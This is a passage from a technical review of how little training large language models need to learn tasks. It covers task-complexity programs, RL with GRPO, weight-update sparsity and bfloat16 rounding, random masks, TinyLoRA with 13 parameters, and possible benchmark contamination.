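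Pretraining did not increase how much an adapter could store. A rank-16 adapter at first stored 0.71 bits per weight on a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model. The random model could not make confident predictions because the numbers in its output layer were too small. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to scale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

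This supports the idea behind small-budget tests: if a pretrained model learns a task with far fewer trained weights than a randomly initialized one, its weights are probably not just better at holding new information. It also shows that an untrained model can fail as a control for a trivial reason, which one extra trainable parameter might fix.

### The shortest program that does the task

All the measures so far depend on how someone trained the model. Task complexity, as defined earlier, does not, because it is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the help of a pretrained model, however anyone finds that program. No method can compute this length, so researchers can only look for short programs, and the length of each one they find is an upper bound on the task's complexity.

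*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* used three kinds of program in its search. The first contains a prompt, compressed using the model's own predictions. The second contains compressed training data, which the program decompresses batch by batch and uses to train the model, much as Bob does with Alice's message. The third contains the weights of a finished LoRA adapter. The program's length doesn't include software libraries or the effort of finding the program.

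Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. The 2025 budgets followed a similar pattern, with the last part of the gap taking far more weights to close than the first.

On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. A control suggests that pretraining was essential. The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B reached 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model.

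Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, compressed data at medium lengths, and stored adapter weights only among the longest. Storing trained weights is therefore an inefficient way to record what a model needed to learn, and counting them will usually overstate the information involved.

LoRA may be part of the reason, since even a small adapter has thousands of weights. The study did not try random masks, which could make much shorter programs. A mask of 100 weights would take 1,600 bits, plus the seed and a few lines of code. If it recovered half of the gap on a task like GSM8K, it would be competitive with the best prompts. A direct comparison on the same model would be easy to run.

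Such a comparison would also check whether EDL overstates how much information the model needs. If fine-tuning has an EDL of 50,000 bits but a 4,000-bit prompt reaches the same score, the model needed far fewer than 50,000 bits, and the high figure reflects inefficient training. Failing to find a shorter prompt would not confirm the EDL figure, because there may be a short program that nobody has found.

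## 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning with very few trained weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. For mathematics problems, a program usually gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. EDL covers only supervised training, so it can't measure how much information a model absorbs from reinforcement learning. A rough count suggests the amount is small, and in one 2026 experiment, training 13 parameters produced a large gain.

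### How much a reward can teach

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. The model samples several answers to each question, and the program turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the other three has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the question contributes nothing.

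Morris and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most 1 bit. In their main experiment, the model answered each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems four times in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. The real total is lower because a predictable reward carries less information. If 76% of the answers are correct, each reward carries about 0.8 bits. GSM8K's worked solutions contain about 30 million bits by the earlier estimate.

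Even so, 90,000 bits is hundreds of times more than 13 numbers can hold, so the small amount of information in the rewards can't be the whole explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest a further reason. Supervised training pushes the model to copy a worked solution's wording and layout as well as its mathematics. With rewards, features unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out over many samples, so style doesn't use up the limited capacity of the trained weights.

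The benefit could instead come from training on the model's own answers, whether or not the training also uses the bad ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested a method that samples answers from the model and trains on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO and changed the model's answers less than training on outside examples did. Morris and colleagues compared reinforcement learning only with training on outside solutions. Training 13 parameters on the model's own correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

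Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the smallest change that makes every answer correct. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 10% of the time, another correct solution 30% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 25% and 75%. The size of this change, measured by KL divergence (a standard distance between two sets of probabilities), is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits. A model that was right only 1% of the time would have to change by 6.6 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore needs to change a model only slightly if it already solves a problem fairly often. It can't start if the model never solves the problem, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with models locked to produce random text.

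### How many weights change

If reinforcement learning needs only a small change to a model, it might leave most weights unchanged even when all of them can be trained. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. They report that it changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

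They looked at ten models and seven algorithms. Three of the algorithms (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) have the model sample new answers during training. The other four (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) train on a fixed set of answers marked as better or worse, and many researchers would not call them reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The largest model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and 86% of its weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 training steps.

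Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. An appendix repeats the count with much stricter limits, and the result changes a lot for some models.

| Model after training | Algorithm | Unchanged, limit 0.00001 | Unchanged, limit 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
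| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The last model appears only in the appendix. Nearly half of its weights changed even by the looser count, so the range of 5% to 30% doesn't cover every model measured.

The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model, froze every weight that had not changed, and trained the rest again. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the retrained model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after full training. This is good evidence that the frozen weights didn't need to change. But the mask came from a completed training run, so unlike a random mask,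 it contains information about the task.

They attribute the pattern mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

### Changes that rounding hides

Many weights appear unchanged only because of low-precision arithmetic. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16, the models performed just as well, but the updates were no longer sparse.

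Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why so few weights change. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Rounding usually erases a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, and a typical update at their learning rate was only 0.000003. The 32-bit copy of the weights keeps these updates, but it takes about 20 of them in the same direction to change the rounded value of a weight of 0.02.

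The limit that Mukherjee and colleagues chose causes a separate error. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test equivalent to comparing the stored numbers exactly. They found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 19%. The 36% figure came from a model trained for a long time on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles.

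Zhu and colleagues think rounding only partly explains why some weights look unchanged. The 32-bit copy accumulates small updates, so a weight that looks the same at the end must have received updates that were tiny or cancelled out. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to move some weights more than others, and rounding hides the smaller changes.

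Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, show how much the weight changes hidden by bfloat16 rounding can affect accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver has to work out who is lying. One training step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, although each weight moved by only about 0.000001. The gain therefore came from a tiny change spread over the whole model. The bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps.

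With their usual settings of 24 questions and eight answers per question, one step would use only 192 rewards, or at most 192 bits if each reward marked an answer right or wrong. The model must already have had most of what the puzzles require. Part of the jump may have come from fixing something simple, such as answers that were in the wrong format or over the length limit.

### Random masks chosen before training

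Finding out after training which weights changed doesn't help an evaluator choose a mask in advance. In *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, Adewuyi (2025) tried to identify the important weights before training with Fisher information, and used random masks only as a baseline. Adewuyi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to sort names alphabetically. Training only a random 1% of the weights (about 4.9 million) matched full training with each of three random masks.

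The random masks barely overlapped with the Fisher mask. They worked only at high learning rates, between 0.00005 and 0.0001, compared with 0.000005 for the Fisher mask and 0.000001 for full training. Adewuyi calls the results preliminary, which is fair because they come from three masks on one small model and one simple task.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, a paper by Adewuyi and two co-authors, extends the tests to mathematics and to a model with 1.5 billion weights. The study is larger but not independent. The researchers trained 20 masks that each selected 1% of the weights, and five masks at each of several smaller sizes.

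| Share trained | Weights, 0.5B model | Weights, 1.5B model | Learning rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 million | 15 million | 0.0001 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 1.5 million | 0.001 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 770,000 | 0.001 | Close to full training or better |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 150,000 | 0.001 to 0.004 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | about 4,000 | 15,000 | 0.005 to 0.01 | Much worse, often with collapse |

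These budgets are larger than those in the 2025 supervised experiments, where training thousands to tens of thousands of random weights could recover 95% of the gap. That is surprising if reinforcement learning needs less information. The small models may be one reason. Another may be that the learning rate was too low, since Xu and Zhang often needed a rate of 0.1 for masks of 0.001% in supervised training. But a higher rate might have made the results worse, because reinforcement learning is less stable and the researchers saw more runs collapse with sparse masks.

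The researchers offer a theory of why many masks work. Reinforcement learning changes the model's answers only slightly at each step, and they argue that only a few directions in weight space affect those answers much. If these directions are spread over many weights, a random mask can reproduce almost any useful step. The theory explains why different masks succeed, but not the size at which they fail. The researchers estimate that the 0.5-billion-weight model had about 44 such directions on the sorting task, so a mask of 4,000 weights has about 90 times as many weights as there are directions. The useful directions may depend more heavily on particular weights than the theory assumes.

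Which weights are trained does make some difference. Training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random mask of the same size. Of the masks Zhu and colleagues compared, the one that trained only the weights contributing most to each matrix's strongest directions gave the worst results. They also found that training small weights outside those directions closely followed full training.

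Some of the random masks' apparent success could also come from rounding, which may lower the score of the full training they are compared with. Gao and Gao list Prime-RL, the software used for the random-mask experiments, among the programs that round in the usual way, which can lose small updates. When they used a rounding method that didn't lose these updates, their models scored 6.1 points higher on average across 25 pairs of runs. The problem affects full training at a learning rate of 0.000001, but random masks trained at 0.0001 or more should largely avoid it.

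The largest of these models has 1.5 billion weights, and the researchers list tests at 70 billion or more as future work.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest budgets come from Morris and colleagues, who did not train a random subset of weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a short list of numbers and uses fixed tables to turn them into changes to whole matrices:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ, where R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

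U, Σ and V come from the pretrained matrix W and describe its strongest directions. Morris and colleagues kept two directions, so R is a two-by-two table. The P tables are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ.

An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of R directly. It needs at least one number per matrix, or 196 for Qwen2.5-7B according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). TinyLoRA needs fewer because several matrices can share the same numbers. The total of 13 is consistent with each group of up to 16 matrices sharing one number. Each trained number then changes nearly all the weights in its group, so these results do not show that a random mask of 13 weights would work as well.

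Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters (26 bytes at 16 bits each) with reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points. Training 120 raised it to 95%, which they describe as 95% of the improvement from full training. That implies a score of about 96% for full training, so training 13 parameters achieved roughly three-quarters of the improvement. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. They estimate that supervised training needs 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to match reinforcement learning. For each parameter count, they tried seven learning rates and reported the best result, averaged over three seeds.

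They also trained the model on harder problems. The six-test average given earlier doesn't show the large differences between the tests. The scores before training and after full training come from another group's experiments, so differences in testing may affect the shares in the last column.

| Test | Before training | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All weights | Gap recovered with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
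| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 103% |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 74% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 11% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 76% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 75% |

On Minerva Math, training 13 numbers produced very little of the gain from full training, but training 196 produced 88% of it. GSM8K is a poor test here because full training added only 3.5 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the whole gain from full training was about five problems.

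The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 needed about 500 trained parameters to reach 95% of the average score after full training, and the 7-billion-weight model needed about 200. Morris and colleagues expect larger models to need even fewer, and think a handful might be enough for models with trillions of weights, but they tested only much smaller models.

### Prior skill or a familiar test

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, so by the storage argument, nearly all the information the model used must have been in the frozen weights.

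The frozen weights could contain a general ability to solve such problems, or they could contain the problems themselves. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training text, and a small change to the weights might be enough to make the model recall them. The storage argument is consistent with both possibilities.

The difference between Qwen and Llama is some evidence for contamination. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama 3 to reach the same score. With 100 trained numbers, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen scored 74% on GSM8K and that of Llama scored 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. They note, citing work by Wu and colleagues, that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples. But the two families also differ in design and in the rest of their training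 text, so Qwen could instead have learned more mathematics.

Llama reached 85% with about 500 numbers, or 1 kilobyte, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The weak result for supervised training is also slight evidence against one form of contamination, that Qwen had memorised GSM8K's published solutions. If it had, training on those solutions should have made it recall them easily, but training 13 numbers this way raised the score by only 7 points. Qwen could still have memorised the questions with differently worded solutions.

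The gains on AIME and AMC may partly reflect memorised answers, because both contests took place before Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and its training text could have included them. Program-generated puzzles are less likely to appear in that text word for word. The one-step gain on knights-and-knaves puzzles therefore fits prior skill better than memorised answers, although Gao and Gao trained every weight rather than a small subset.

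Some of the improvement may come from a change in style rather than from new reasoning or memory. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and mainly has to present it differently, for example by writing longer solutions. In their training runs, larger budgets tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards. Format also seems to affect the starting scores. In one experiment, the 3-billion-weight Qwen apparently rose by more than 10 points to 70% on GSM8K, so it must have started below 60%, whereas the other group's score for the same model before training was 76%.

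Another control is to train the model with random rewards. If it improves when the rewards don't depend on its answers, it can't have learned from them which answers were correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes this as a test of what a model can do, and proves that with such rewards, changing the answer checker makes no difference to training, provided the change affects nothing else in the process. The paper adds that an improvement still doesn't show that the model had the complete capability beforehand.

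The most direct test of contamination would be to train 13 parameters as before, then test the model on problems written after its training text was collected. If the score rose as much on those as on GSM8K, memorised answers could not explain the gain. Changing the names and numbers in old problems would be easier, but the model might still have memorised how to solve them.
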